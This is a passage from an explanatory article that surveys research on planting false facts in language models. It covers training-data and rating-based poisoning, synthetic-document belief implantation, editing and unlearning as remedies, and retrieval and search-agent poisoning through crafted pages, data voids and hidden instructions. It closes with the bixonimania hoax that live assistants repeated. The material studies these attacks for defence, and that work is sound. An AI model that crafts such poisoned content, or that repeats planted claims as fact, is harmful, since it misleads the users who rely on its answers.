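The same researchers also used real misinformation from Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on 100 short passages based on the posts, mixed into 256,000 tokens of other training text. The passages made up 1.76% of the total, or about 4,500 tokens, fewer than in three of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents. They then asked the model for summaries and briefings about the fires. Of 36 answers, 15 said that people had been arrested for arson, compared with three after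 training on corrected posts and one after training on neutral text.

Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183, so someone checking for the false figure would have missed the other eight. In a follow-up, passages that gave the correct number, 24, but called the charges "arrests for arson" produced the false claim in 58% of answers, while passages with the wrong number and the correct legal wording never produced it.

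These small amounts of false text worked because they came late and in a short training run. Someone who posts false text on the web can't normally arrange that, but someone who rates a chatbot's answers may be able to. Many chatbots let users give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and some companies use the ratings in post-training. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker who can only type prompts and rate the replies. The attacker tells the model to flip a coin and give a true statement for heads and a false one for tails, then presses thumbs-up whenever the false one appears.

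The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them from the attacker. One false claim was that a "wag" is an African jungle animal. In multiple-choice questions about such invented things, the model chose the false option 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker had added a question like "What is a wag?" to the prompt. For false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. Here too the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. One hundred were enough for a clear effect, and the model still chose the false news 73% of the time when the data included 10,000 ordinary ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the ordinary ratings do little to counter the false claim because they concern other subjects, which is much the same reason that clean text fails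 to dilute a trigger.

The multiple-choice format made the attack easier because it offered the model the false answer. The model answered open questions about the invented things and the news as it had before the attack, even with 2,000 poisoned ratings among 5,000. With 5,000 among 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Ratings were evidently a weak way to plant a falsehood. When the researchers wrote the false training examples themselves instead of using the coin-flip prompts, the model repeated the falsehood in 93% of its answers to open questions.

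## How firmly does a model hold a planted fact, and can it be removed?

A model can repeat a false claim whenever someone asks about it, yet not use it when answering other questions. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false capital cities, then asked one of them for the currency of Chile's capital. It correctly answered the Chilean peso. When they told it to name the capital first, it wrote "Berlin" and then gave the currency as the euro. They put 231 questions of this kind to three models. The answers fitted the false city 63 times when the model had to name the capital first, and once when it didn't.

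A planted fact that appears only in reply to a direct question does less harm than one that also affects advice, summaries and calculations. Researchers call this difference belief depth. The term describes how a model behaves and doesn't imply that models have beliefs as people do.

### Facts implanted with synthetic documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant 24 false facts as deeply as possible and measured how well they had succeeded. For each fact, they started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. A language model turned the description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. At about 500 tokens each, these came to 20 million tokens per fact, which cost $16 to $80 to generate. The researchers then trained a finished chatbot, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama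 3.3, on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

The facts ranged from plausible to absurd. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, so the model had learned nothing that contradicted them. One was that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. Others contradicted older news or specialist knowledge, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The "egregious" ones contradicted basic knowledge, for instance that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

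Slocum and colleagues used three kinds of test. One of their false facts, that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F), shows how the tests worked.

- **Use in related tasks.** They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, to describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Survival under challenge.** They told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns.
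- **Resemblance to real knowledge.** They used probes, which are simple classifiers that try to tell true statements from false ones using the numbers a model computes internally as it reads them.

The models used most of the implanted facts in related tasks and kept to them under challenge, often defending them with details from the synthetic documents. Giving a reasoning model more time to think, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference. When a false fact was only stated in the prompt, the model also used it in related tasks but often gave it up when challenged. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a smaller model to accept whatever facts its prompt contained. Even that model gave way to a doubtful user more often than models with the fact trained into their weights.

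The egregious facts were brittle. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An ordinary probe classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true, but not the egregious ones. A stricter probe, trained to pick out implanted falsehoods, caught most of them but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed for the wrong reason, because their synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise. Still, the facts with the least text against them generally took hold best, which agrees with the simple calculation about competing text.

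The false answers usually began to appear after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, and the egregious facts needed more. This is far more than the 250 documents it takes to install a backdoor. These counts don't translate directly into numbers of web pages, because the planted documents made up half of the training data at this stage.

When the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but wrote them from a wider range of instructions, answers to direct questions barely changed, but the model's use of the false facts in related tasks improved a great deal. Attributing the claims to famous institutions made no difference, while replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests. The training documents were all in English, but the false answers appeared just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Churina and colleagues,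 who used smaller models, found that false facts transferred only imperfectly between languages. Larger models took up the false facts at least as well as smaller ones.

Implanting one fact can also affect unrelated knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things, including Hogwarts and an invented "Ondari River", were real or fictional. Models trained on a single false fact became worse at telling the two apart, although their scores on three standard benchmarks barely changed. An implanted idea can pass tests of belief depth and still not behave like a real one in later training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) implanted the idea that exploiting flaws in a scoring system is acceptable. It passed such tests but did not steer what the model learned next.

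### Documents labelled as false

Slocum and colleagues found that putting a clear warning on false documents weakened a model's belief in egregious planted facts but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. They tested three warnings, each placed at the top of every synthetic document. The first said that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The second also listed which parts were false. The third announced a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

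The model could understand the warnings. When the researchers asked it whether a labelled document was trustworthy, it easily recognised that the document wasn't. They couldn't tell whether the model failed to use this ability during training or learned the claims in spite of it. Training rewards a model for predicting the sentences below a warning, whatever the warning says, so it is less surprising that the model learned the claims.

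Labeling the facts as false did work when the researchers replaced the documents with example conversations. Each conversation started with an instruction that a set of facts was false and that the assistant must pretend they were true. After this training, the model gave the true answers when the instruction was removed. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to state the false facts as part of playing a role, rather than in its normal answers. The same instruction was less effective when placed above ordinary documents.

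An April Fools' label or a "satire" notice may therefore do little to stop a model learning a plausible joke if enough copies reach the training data. The experiment doesn't show that a fact-check would also plant the hoax it repeats, because the test documents asserted the claim for hundreds of words after a short warning, while a fact-check argues against it throughout.

### From a false answer to a wrong decision

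In Tian and Rizoiu's guessing game, a fixed program picks whichever of eight city cards best fits the model's seven yes-or-no answers. The model never sees the cards. This made-up board is for a model trained to say that the capital of France is Berlin. None of the questions mentions Oslo, the eighth card, so seven noes would point to it.

| Is the capital of France one of these? | Answer if Paris | Answer if Berlin | Example answers |
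|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, Madrid, Cairo, Tokyo | Yes | No | No |
| Berlin, Madrid, Lima, Tokyo | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris, Berlin, Cairo, Lima | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rome, Cairo, Lima, Tokyo | No | No | No |
| Paris, Madrid, Rome, Lima | Yes | No | Yes |
| Berlin, Madrid, Rome, Cairo | No | Yes | No |
| Paris, Berlin, Rome, Tokyo | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only four of the seven questions distinguish Paris from Berlin. If the model follows Berlin on one of them and Paris on the other three, the program still picks Paris. In the example, the model follows Berlin on two, so its answers match each of Paris, Berlin and Lima on five of the seven questions. The program breaks the tie using how strongly the model favoured each answer. If the model had followed Berlin on a third, Berlin would have been the clear winner.

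The eight models nearly always preferred the false capital on direct questions, but in the game they led the program to the false card only 3% to 21% of the time.

The game's tolerance for a single mistake explains some of this gap, but not most of it. In the smallest model, which had the highest rate, Tian and Rizoiu looked at individual questions that separated the two capitals. Its answers matched the false capital on 42% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for truthfully trained models. The false capital already had much less influence before the program chose a card.

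The false training also caused mistakes with no obvious link to the planted city, as Lima's place in the tie suggests. One model with 9 billion parameters picked the right card 88.1% of the time after truthful training and 61.7% after false training. The false capital accounted for fewer than half of the extra errors.

Planted facts could also change a model's decision even when its direct answer was still correct. After 500 false statements per country, the smallest model switched from the true card to the false one on 63 boards. Of these, 26 belonged to the 15 cases in which it still preferred the true capital, so asking only for the capital would not have revealed those changes.

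These false facts seem much shallower than the ones Slocum and colleagues implanted, probably because of the training text. Tian and Rizoiu repeated each false capital in a handful of sentence patterns, while Slocum and colleagues' documents described the consequences of each claim in thousands of different settings. In the smaller models' training text, Tian and Rizoiu also left hundreds of true statements about the same country. Even with 4,000 false statements per country, the rate of false cards was no more than 20% in the six models they tested at that dose. Capitals are also unusually well known. Someone who pastes one sentence across the web is therefore more likely to change a model's answer to a quiz question than its reasoning.

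### The bushfire story

The Facebook claims about the Australian bushfires are more realistic than false capitals because they combined a wrong number with a wrong story, as real misinformation often does. Tian and Rizoiu gave twelve prompts to the models trained on these posts. Ten of the prompts didn't mention arson, yet they produced 13 of the 15 answers claiming arrests for arson. The claim was most common in answers to requests for a public briefing, appearing in seven of nine.

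The models reproduced the story more consistently than the number, and some answers gave the number of people arrested as 13 or 133 instead of 183. In the follow-up that varied the wording, models trained on the phrase "arrests for arson" never described the 24 people as charged over deliberately lit fires, while models trained on the accurate wording did so in at least half of their answers.

Tian and Rizoiu also asked the models directly how many people police had charged with deliberately lighting fires. As training went on, the planted answer, 183, fell from 22 of 48 replies to three, and most of those replies changed to 133. The researchers then used each reply to decide whether the number exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. Both decisions should have been no, because the correct count is 24. Although fewer replies gave the planted number, wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86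 of 96.

The false posts don't explain that whole rise, because wrong decisions also rose after neutral training, from 55 to 68. The final levels are better evidence, with 86 wrong decisions after the false posts, 68 after neutral text and 48 after corrected posts. No model learned the right count, even from the corrected posts. These results come from one small model and one claim, and the number of false arrest stories varied from two to eight in 12 across three training runs.

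### Correcting a model by training it further

Further training on other material does not reliably remove a planted fact. Instruction tuning removed much of the brand preference that Graf and colleagues had planted. But in Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, further training on text that left out the affected countries raised the number of answers that began with the false capital from 121 to 146 out of 165.

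Training on the true statements works much better for direct questions. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu replaced every true statement about the chosen capitals with a false one. They then trained the model on the true statements for about two million tokens, a tiny amount compared with pretraining, and it went back to preferring the true capital in 96% to 100% of comparisons.

The correction restored the true fact, but the same model could no longer use it to play the game. It picked the right card 10.8% of the time, down from between 81% and 94% before the correction and slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. A truthfully trained model scored 88.4% after the same correction. The corrected model led the program to the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, so it wasn't returning to the planted answer. Instead, its yes-or-no answers had become close to random.

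That collapse may be specific to an extreme case. Tian and Rizoiu also tested a mix of true and false statements, which is closer to what happens on the web. There, correction brought the direct answers back to 98.8%, and game accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. The planted fact still had some influence. Corrected models favoured the true capital by a much smaller margin than models never trained on the false one. When told to use the false capital in the game, corrected models did so on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for the models never trained on it. The researchers also tried correction on two larger models from other families, but those lost the ability to play even without any false training, so the planted facts can't explain the collapse in those models.

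Corrective training takes little computing time, but someone first has to notice the false claim and know the true answer. They also have to test the model afterwards with more than the direct question.

### Editing single facts

Editing methods skip most of the training by looking for the weights that link a subject to an answer, such as France to Paris, and overwriting that link. Some evidence suggests that false facts may be stored in specific parts of a model. Churina and colleagues found that answers often flipped abruptly from true to false during training, and that the change was concentrated in the model's last layers. Copying the internal state of an unpoisoned model into the poisoned one at a single point restored up to 56.8% of the flipped answers. Because this technique requires an unpoisoned copy of the model, it is more useful for locating the damage than for repairing it.

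Editing methods do poorly outside their own tests. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compares the usual way of scoring edits with a test closer to real use. On one common set of questions, the success rate of ROME, a well-known method, fell from 96% to 74% under the second test, and the rate for another method, MEND, fell from 97% to 29%. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) adds questions that mean the opposite of the edited statement. A method that had really changed the fact should score very low on these questions. From the results, the researchers concluded that most of the apparent success comes from shortcuts that ignore the meaning of the question.

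Slocum and colleagues inserted their false facts with a recent editing method, AlphaEdit, which often changed one aspect of a claim but not the rest. Giving it more rewordings of the same claim didn't reliably help. These studies mostly inserted new facts rather than removing planted ones, but removing a false fact by editing is the same operation with the true answer as the target. An edit might correct the answer to "Who said this?" for the Thucydides quotation, but it would be much less likely to correct an essay that relied on the attribution.

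### Unlearning

Unlearning methods start from the false documents instead of the true answer. They adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on those documents. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this restores the original knowledge or only removes the false version. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 3,000 passages full of errors, such as Nelson Mandela being born in the United States. Each error appeared about 60 times. In the version with the most unrelated material mixed in, the model's accuracy on 1,051 facts about 50 famous people fell from 66% to 44%.

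They then tried three methods. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse, making the false passages less likely. The second method uses KL divergence (a measure of how much two sets of predictions differ) to push the model's predictions on those passages away from what they were. The third, negative preference optimisation (NPO), treats the false passages as examples of bad answers. The table shows the results, from a slightly milder version of the experiment, for facts that the model knew before the false training and got wrong after it.

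| Method | True answer recovered | New wrong answer | Planted answer kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 73% | 20% | 6% |
| KL divergence | 39% | 50% | 11% |
| Gradient ascent | 21% | 66% | 12% |

All three methods removed most of the planted answers, but gradient ascent and the KL method usually failed to restore the true ones. Gradient ascent also lost 32% of the facts that had survived the false training, and the KL method lost 26%, compared with under 4% for NPO. Checking only whether the planted answers were gone would have made the three methods look nearly equal.

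NPO recovered the true answers without using any text that contained them, so the answers must still have been in the weights. It worked best for facts that the model had originally learned well, such as citizenship, and often failed for causes of death and awards. An invented disease has no true answer to recover, so the right output would be that the model has no information about such a disease. Rezaei and colleagues didn't test this, but the many new wrong answers in the table suggest that it may be hard to achieve.

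The experiment also made unlearning easier than it would be in practice. The researchers knew exactly which passages were false, and both the training on those passages and the unlearning changed only the same small set of added weights. When they planted vaguer errors by putting the famous people's names into unrelated Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell from 67% to 31%, and none of the unlearning methods raised it by more than two points. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar problem with planted behaviours, citing a 2025 study by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which existing methods often failed to remove the effects of poisoned data.

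### Retraining, and working around the planted fact

The only way to be sure a planted fact is gone is to delete every copy of the false documents and train the model again from the beginning. Rezaei and colleagues call this computationally infeasible for large models. Pretraining in *Olmo 3* used 5.9 trillion tokens, nearly three million times as many as Tian and Rizoiu used for their correction, so nobody would repeat such a run to fix one false capital. However, developers regularly train new models, and leaving a known hoax out of the next training set takes little work once they have found it and its copies, though finding them is hard.

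Until then, a developer or user can put the correct information in the prompt. When Tian and Rizoiu gave their bushfire models a short account of the difference between arrests, charges and other legal action, none of the 12 answers still included the claim that people had been arrested for arson, though three still gave a wrong number of charges. The models' weights hadn't changed, so the false story could return whenever a prompt left out the correction.

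## How does a planted page get into an answer built from web search?

Text in a model's prompt can override what the model learned in training, as Tian and Rizoiu's correction of the bushfire story did. A planted page can do the same in an assistant that searches the web, but it must rank among the few pages the assistant reads, and the model must choose the page's claim over any conflicting claims from the other pages or from training.

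Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, gave the first full statement of these conditions, which they called the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The chance of a false answer is roughly a product of two terms:

P(false answer) = P(assistant reads the page) × P(model adopts the claim, once it has read the page)

If either term is near zero, the attack fails. Many experiments measure only the second term and assume that the page has already ranked.

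### Five texts among millions

The "RAG" in the title stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from retrieved documents. Zou and colleagues built simple RAG systems on three collections of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million passages from Wikipedia and other web documents. A program turned the question and every passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then gave the model the five passages most similar to the question.

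The researchers chose 100 questions for each collection, picked a wrong answer to each question, and had GPT-4 write five short passages supporting each wrong answer. For the question of who runs OpenAI, one passage said that Tim Cook had moved there from Apple. The researchers assumed that the attacker could add these passages to the collection but couldn't see the rest of it or try out the retrieval program or the model.

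When Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers, the systems gave the planted answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. The collection's size offered little protection because hardly any of its millions of passages were about any given question.

Each planted passage had one part that resembled the question and another that stated the false answer. Tests on the smallest collection showed that it needed both. The system always retrieved passages that only repeated the question, but they produced the planted answer just 3% of the time. Passages that only stated the false answer filled about half of the five retrieval places and produced it 69% of the time.

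The planted passages had almost no effect on other questions. The system retrieved a planted passage for 0.3% of 1,000 such questions, and none of the answers changed. Someone checking the system's general accuracy would probably not notice anything wrong.

The success rates were high largely because five planted passages competed for five places, so the model often read nothing else. When the system read 50 passages instead, success on the 5.2-million-passage collection fell from 99% to 41%, which is still high given that only about a tenth of those passages were planted. An agent that could search several times before answering gave the planted answer to between 52% and 72% of the questions.

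### Attacks with a single document

Later attacks needed only one document per question. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) describes a document that covers every element of the question, includes a full chain of evidence and is written to appear backed by an authority in the field. Putting all the evidence in one place is meant to give the document an advantage over true information scattered across several others.

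In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) presented the false answer as an update. Each document gives the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and lists several institutions that supposedly agree with the change. In one example, the invented evidence is a set of newly catalogued studio contracts showing that Hugh Grant, rather than Greg Wise, played Willoughby in the 1995 film of *Sense and Sensibility*. These documents produced the planted answer 61% to 91% of the time.

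That result comes from much easier conditions than Zou and colleagues' test. Lu and colleagues took their questions from the same three sources but kept only a small part of each collection, between 115 and 9,139 passages. The models they tested were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Success was lowest in the largest collection, at 61% to 63%, though its questions also differed from those for the other two.

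Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Confundo* that earlier attacks worked much less well in realistic systems. These systems cut documents into chunks before indexing them, which can split a planted passage in two. Users also word their questions in ways the attacker didn't expect. Even a slight rewording could halve an attack's success, though in Zou and colleagues' own test, rewording had lowered the success rate by only 6 to 12 percentage points. Hu and colleagues then trained a model to write passages that still work when documents are chunked and questions are reworded. Their method was up to 1.68 times as effective as earlier ones at planting wrong answers.

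In all of these experiments, the attacker could put text straight into the collection. On the open web, a search engine also ranks pages by factors such as links and users' clicks, so a page that closely matches the question may still rank too low for an assistant to read it.

### Data voids

A planted page ranks most easily in a data void, a search for which few other pages compete. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) introduced the term, which also covers searches that return mainly deeply problematic material. Michael Golebiewski worked on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and danah boyd was a researcher at Microsoft and the institute Data & Society.

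One of Golebiewski and boyd's examples was Harrold-Oklaunion, a place in Texas with about 500 people. Google and Bing reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page consisted mostly of listings that companies such as AccuWeather generate automatically for every town. Bing recorded so few searches for the name in February 2018 that Golebiewski and boyd thought they had probably made them all themselves. They thought anyone could get a new website onto that first page with a little search optimisation. Few users would look further, since less than 3% of Bing searches led to the second page.

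A made-up example shows how much the competition matters. Suppose that someone plants two pages and that an assistant reads the top five results.

- **On an obscure topic**, the search engine may find only five relevant pages in total. The assistant then reads both planted pages, however badly they rank, and they make up 40% of its evidence. If the other three are automatic listings that don't address the question, every page that answers it gives the false answer.
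- **On a well-covered topic**, there may be 5,000 relevant pages. Five chosen at random would include a planted page about 0.2% of the time. Search engines don't choose at random, but to get both pages into the top five, the attacker would have to outrank at least 4,995 of the 4,998 honest ones. Even then, the three honest pages next to them would probably contradict the claim, and so would the model's training.

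Both terms of the product are therefore high in a void. A popular subject can also contain voids, because a void depends on how many pages answer the particular question. Many pages cover technology journalists, for instance, but when a BBC reporter planted a page ranking them by hot-dog eating, no other pages competed with it.

Some voids open suddenly, as one did in November 2017 when a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, a town that hardly anyone had searched for before. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit had connected the town, and then the gunman, to the left-wing antifa movement, and the claim reached the first page of search results. Newsweek then ran the headline "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders, According to Far-Right Media", which search engines cut off after "Murders", removing the attribution to far-right media.

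Other voids form around phrases that only one group uses. Before 2015, almost nobody but white supremacists used the phrase "black on white crime" on web pages, so people who searched for it found mainly their material. Someone who invents a false fact can also create a void by giving it a new name. Anybody who searched for "bixonimania" before the hoax became known could have found only pages that the experimenters had written or inspired.

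Golebiewski and boyd argued that removing bad pages from a data void wouldn't work for long, because new ones could easily replace them. Someone has to publish good pages instead. This is hard to do for an invented disease, since doctors have no reason to write about it until the hoax has spread.

### One false article at the top of the results

Attackers whose page ranks first don't need a void. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested how a single false article in first place affects search agents. These are AI systems that choose what to search for and which results to open, and they may go through many rounds before answering.

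The researchers had GPT-5 write four small imaginary webs about invented companies, laws and events, so that the agents couldn't answer from memory. The webs had 15,476 articles on 77 sites. The researchers then removed any question that GPT-5 could often answer without searching, which left 587. Each search returned ten results, and the agents could use the search and reading tools for up to 100 rounds. In half of the runs, the first result of the first search was a detailed false article written for that question. The table shows how often four of the six models gave the correct answer. The other two, o4-mini and o1-mini, failed almost completely even without the false article.

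| Model | Normal results | False article ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, though the sample was small and came from only one of the four webs. The questions were answerable, and several independent articles supported each true claim, while the false claim usually appeared only once.

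The agents rarely looked for that support. GPT-5 used its tools 6.6 times per question when the false article was present and 6.5 times when it wasn't. The models also remained confident in their wrong answers. But searching more didn't guarantee a correct answer. In one case GPT-5 used its tools 162 times and still put a series of events in the wrong order.

The design may have made agents unusually likely to rely on the false article. No single true article contained the complete answer, so an agent had to piece it together from several, while the false article made detailed claims about exactly the right subject. The models also had no prior knowledge of these imaginary worlds to check it against. They would usually know something about a real topic, so accuracy might fall less.

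Shah and Ozgur put the false article at the top of the search results themselves, so their study doesn't show how likely an attacker is to reach that position. They suspected that the agents treated a high rank as a sign of reliability, but they didn't test lower positions. The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025.

### What makes a page convincing

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, June 2026) tested more and newer models and varied the planted pages. The researchers gave 13 models 44 requests for advice on health, finance, law and consumer technology. They took ten real Google results and replaced either the first or the first three with fabricated ones promoting a particular product or service. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's answer recommended that product or service. Like Shah and Ozgur, they assumed that the attacker's pages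 had already reached the search results.

How often models recommended the planted product depended on the kind of planted material and varied widely from model to model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended it, GPT-5.4-mini did so in two of 264 cases, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 31.4% of cases. The average for all 13 models was 13.4%.

| Planted material | Average success, 13 models | Success on Gemini 3 Flash |
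|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the agent, hidden in a page's code | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| False claims hidden in the same way | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A false search summary for a page that doesn't make the claim | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page that seems to come from an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that seem independent | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| An institutional page, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 65.9% |

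These models seem fairly good at resisting prompt injection, since hidden commands almost always failed, but most were still vulnerable to planted claims.

Several pages that seemed to agree were much more persuasive than a single page. When Chen and colleagues varied the number of seemingly independent pages shown to Gemini 3 Flash, the attack succeeded 39% of the time with one page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Extra copies of the same institutional page made almost no difference. The model apparently discounted obvious repetition but failed to detect that three differently worded pages had one author. This is a problem for any defence that relies on agreement among a majority of sources.

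On average, the three pages that cited each other did better still. All their support went back to one fabricated page, the same kind of circular reporting that gave the Brazilian aardvark its references. But on Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, pages that didn't cite each other worked slightly better.

Looking professional helped a planted page even without other sources. A single page with an institutional name, credentials and academic formatting succeeded about one time in seven across the 13 models. Li, Cao and colleagues had found a similar preference for formal text during training.

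The evidence on recency is weaker. Lu and colleagues' documents, which presented the false answer as an update, matched or beat the best rival attack in every comparison, with a lead of up to 11 percentage points. But the documents also listed several authorities that supposedly agreed, so the results can't be attributed to recency alone.

Once fabricated pages were among the ten search results, their rank made no significant difference. Chen and colleagues moved them to the top, middle and bottom of the list, and Gemini 3 Flash accepted them about equally often in each position. Shah and Ozgur's suspicion about high ranks may still be right, because the agents in the two studies received different things. Chen and colleagues' agents got the search results and, where available, the text of the pages. Shah and Ozgur's agents saw only titles, short summaries and site names, and had to choose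 which pages to open. A high rank may matter mainly because it gets a page opened.

The two most resistant models seem to have avoided the planted claims in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often noted that the planted results looked coordinated and based its answer on the other results. GPT-5.4-mini searched very little, which suggests that it relied on what it had learned in training.

Relying on prior knowledge fails when the model has none, as a further test showed. Chen and colleagues asked both models to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, a recent AI agent program, after planting three pages that praised an add-on that didn't exist. GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in all ten cases and gave the command to install it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time, but it also dismissed OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe in eight of ten cases when there were no planted pages.

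Counting only outright recommendations also misses some of the planted pages' influence. The researchers had GPT-5.4-mini score how far each answer had moved towards the attacker's aim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among the failed attacks that used pages citing each other, 15% still moved the answer by at least 0.3. GPT-5.4-mini was also one of the models being tested, but its judgments matched those of a Claude model on a sample.

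### True pages that answer a different question

A relevant page can mislead an agent even when everything on it is true. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted true information that answered a question close to the one the agent was working on. For example, an agent asked which film won the Oscar for Best Picture might find an accurate page about the film that the presenters first announced by mistake. If the agent doesn't read the page carefully, it may give that film as the winner.

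The researchers tested three models on 100 questions from each of four standard sets. For three of the sets, they mixed the planted documents with real Google results and ranked them all by similarity to the agent's query. For the fourth, they added the planted documents to a fixed local collection. Unlike in the previous two studies, the planted documents had to outrank others to appear in the results, but a real search engine did not do the ranking.

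Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points across the 12 combinations of model and question set. Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model built for search, had the largest fall, from 69.3% to 52.0%. In one combination, Gemini 3 Flash improved from 43.0% to 52.3%. It seldom adopted the neighbouring answer there, and in at least one case it used that answer as a clue to the right one.

Some of the differences between agents seem to come from which search results they open. Tongyi DeepResearch lost 17.3 points and Gemini 3 Flash lost 3.3 on the same questions. Planted documents appeared in both models' search results in all 100 runs that the researchers examined, but Tongyi DeepResearch opened at least one of them in 74 runs, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in two.

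A seller could exploit this weakness without lying. If a user asks for a laptop under a certain weight, the agent might recommend one that is too heavy because its page matches the rest of the request. Fact-checking wouldn't help because the page is accurate, so the agent has to check whether the page answers the user's question. Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to keep the question's exact conditions in view and to state what each piece of evidence supported before using it. On one question set, this reduced the share of answers taken from the neighbouring question from 20.7% to 14.3%.

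## What happened when experimenters planted false facts for live assistants?

Experimenters can't choose where a planted page ranks on the live web. They can only publish it and wait for a search engine to find it. Since 2024, experimenters have done this with an invented disease and two invented championships, and each time several well-known assistants repeated the claim.

### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show students where language models get their information. She told Rachel Feltman, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that few students knew this, and neither did some people working in AI. Her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens turns the eyelids pink. The name is a clue to doctors that the condition is fake, because "-mania" is a psychiatric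 term.

The first of two blog posts went up on 16 March 2024 on Medium, a site where anyone can publish. Two papers followed on Preprints.org, a server for research that hasn't yet been peer reviewed. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) appeared on 26 April under the names Izgubljenovic, Tippet, Thurberg and Deep. *Bixonimania* (2024), credited to Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, appeared on 6 May. All of these people and their university are fictitious. The lead author's full name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser".

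The first paper claimed that a program could detect the disease with 92% accuracy, and called this "an impressive feat as this entire paper is made up". Its acknowledgements included thanks to a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab on the USS Enterprise. The second described a trial on "fifty made-up individuals". Both named the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation as a funder. Readers needed some background knowledge to spot other clues. The papers defined blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, the range from green to red, and the second sorted its patients into skin types such as Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI.

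Somebody who read only the abstracts would have missed nearly all of this. Neither abstract states that the disease is invented, and the first gives a prevalence of one in 90,000, which looks like an ordinary medical statistic. The second paper's reference list includes three articles about bixonimania, supposedly from real dermatology journals. Retrieval systems often pass a model only part of a document, so an assistant could repeat the abstract without receiving the later text that states the disease is invented.

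Chris Stokel-Walker reported the results in Nature in April 2026. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* quotes several of the assistants' answers from that article, all given in April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Some assistants answered before the first preprint went online, so the blog posts must have been enough. Osmanovic Thunström hadn't expected so few mentions to be enough.

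She had designed the experiment around Common Crawl and training data, but the assistants that had picked up the hoax by the end of April almost certainly found it through search. Only about six weeks had passed since the first blog post, and a new page usually takes many months to reach a released model.

Some of the answers are weaker evidence than they seem because, as Smithsonian magazine notes, they came from asking about bixonimania by name. A model that has never seen the word may still answer as if the disease exists because the question implies that it does, and it could call any unfamiliar illness "intriguing and relatively rare". The experimenters could have checked this by also asking about a second made-up disease that nobody had written about. Without that comparison, the best evidence comes from users who described symptoms and were given the name in reply.

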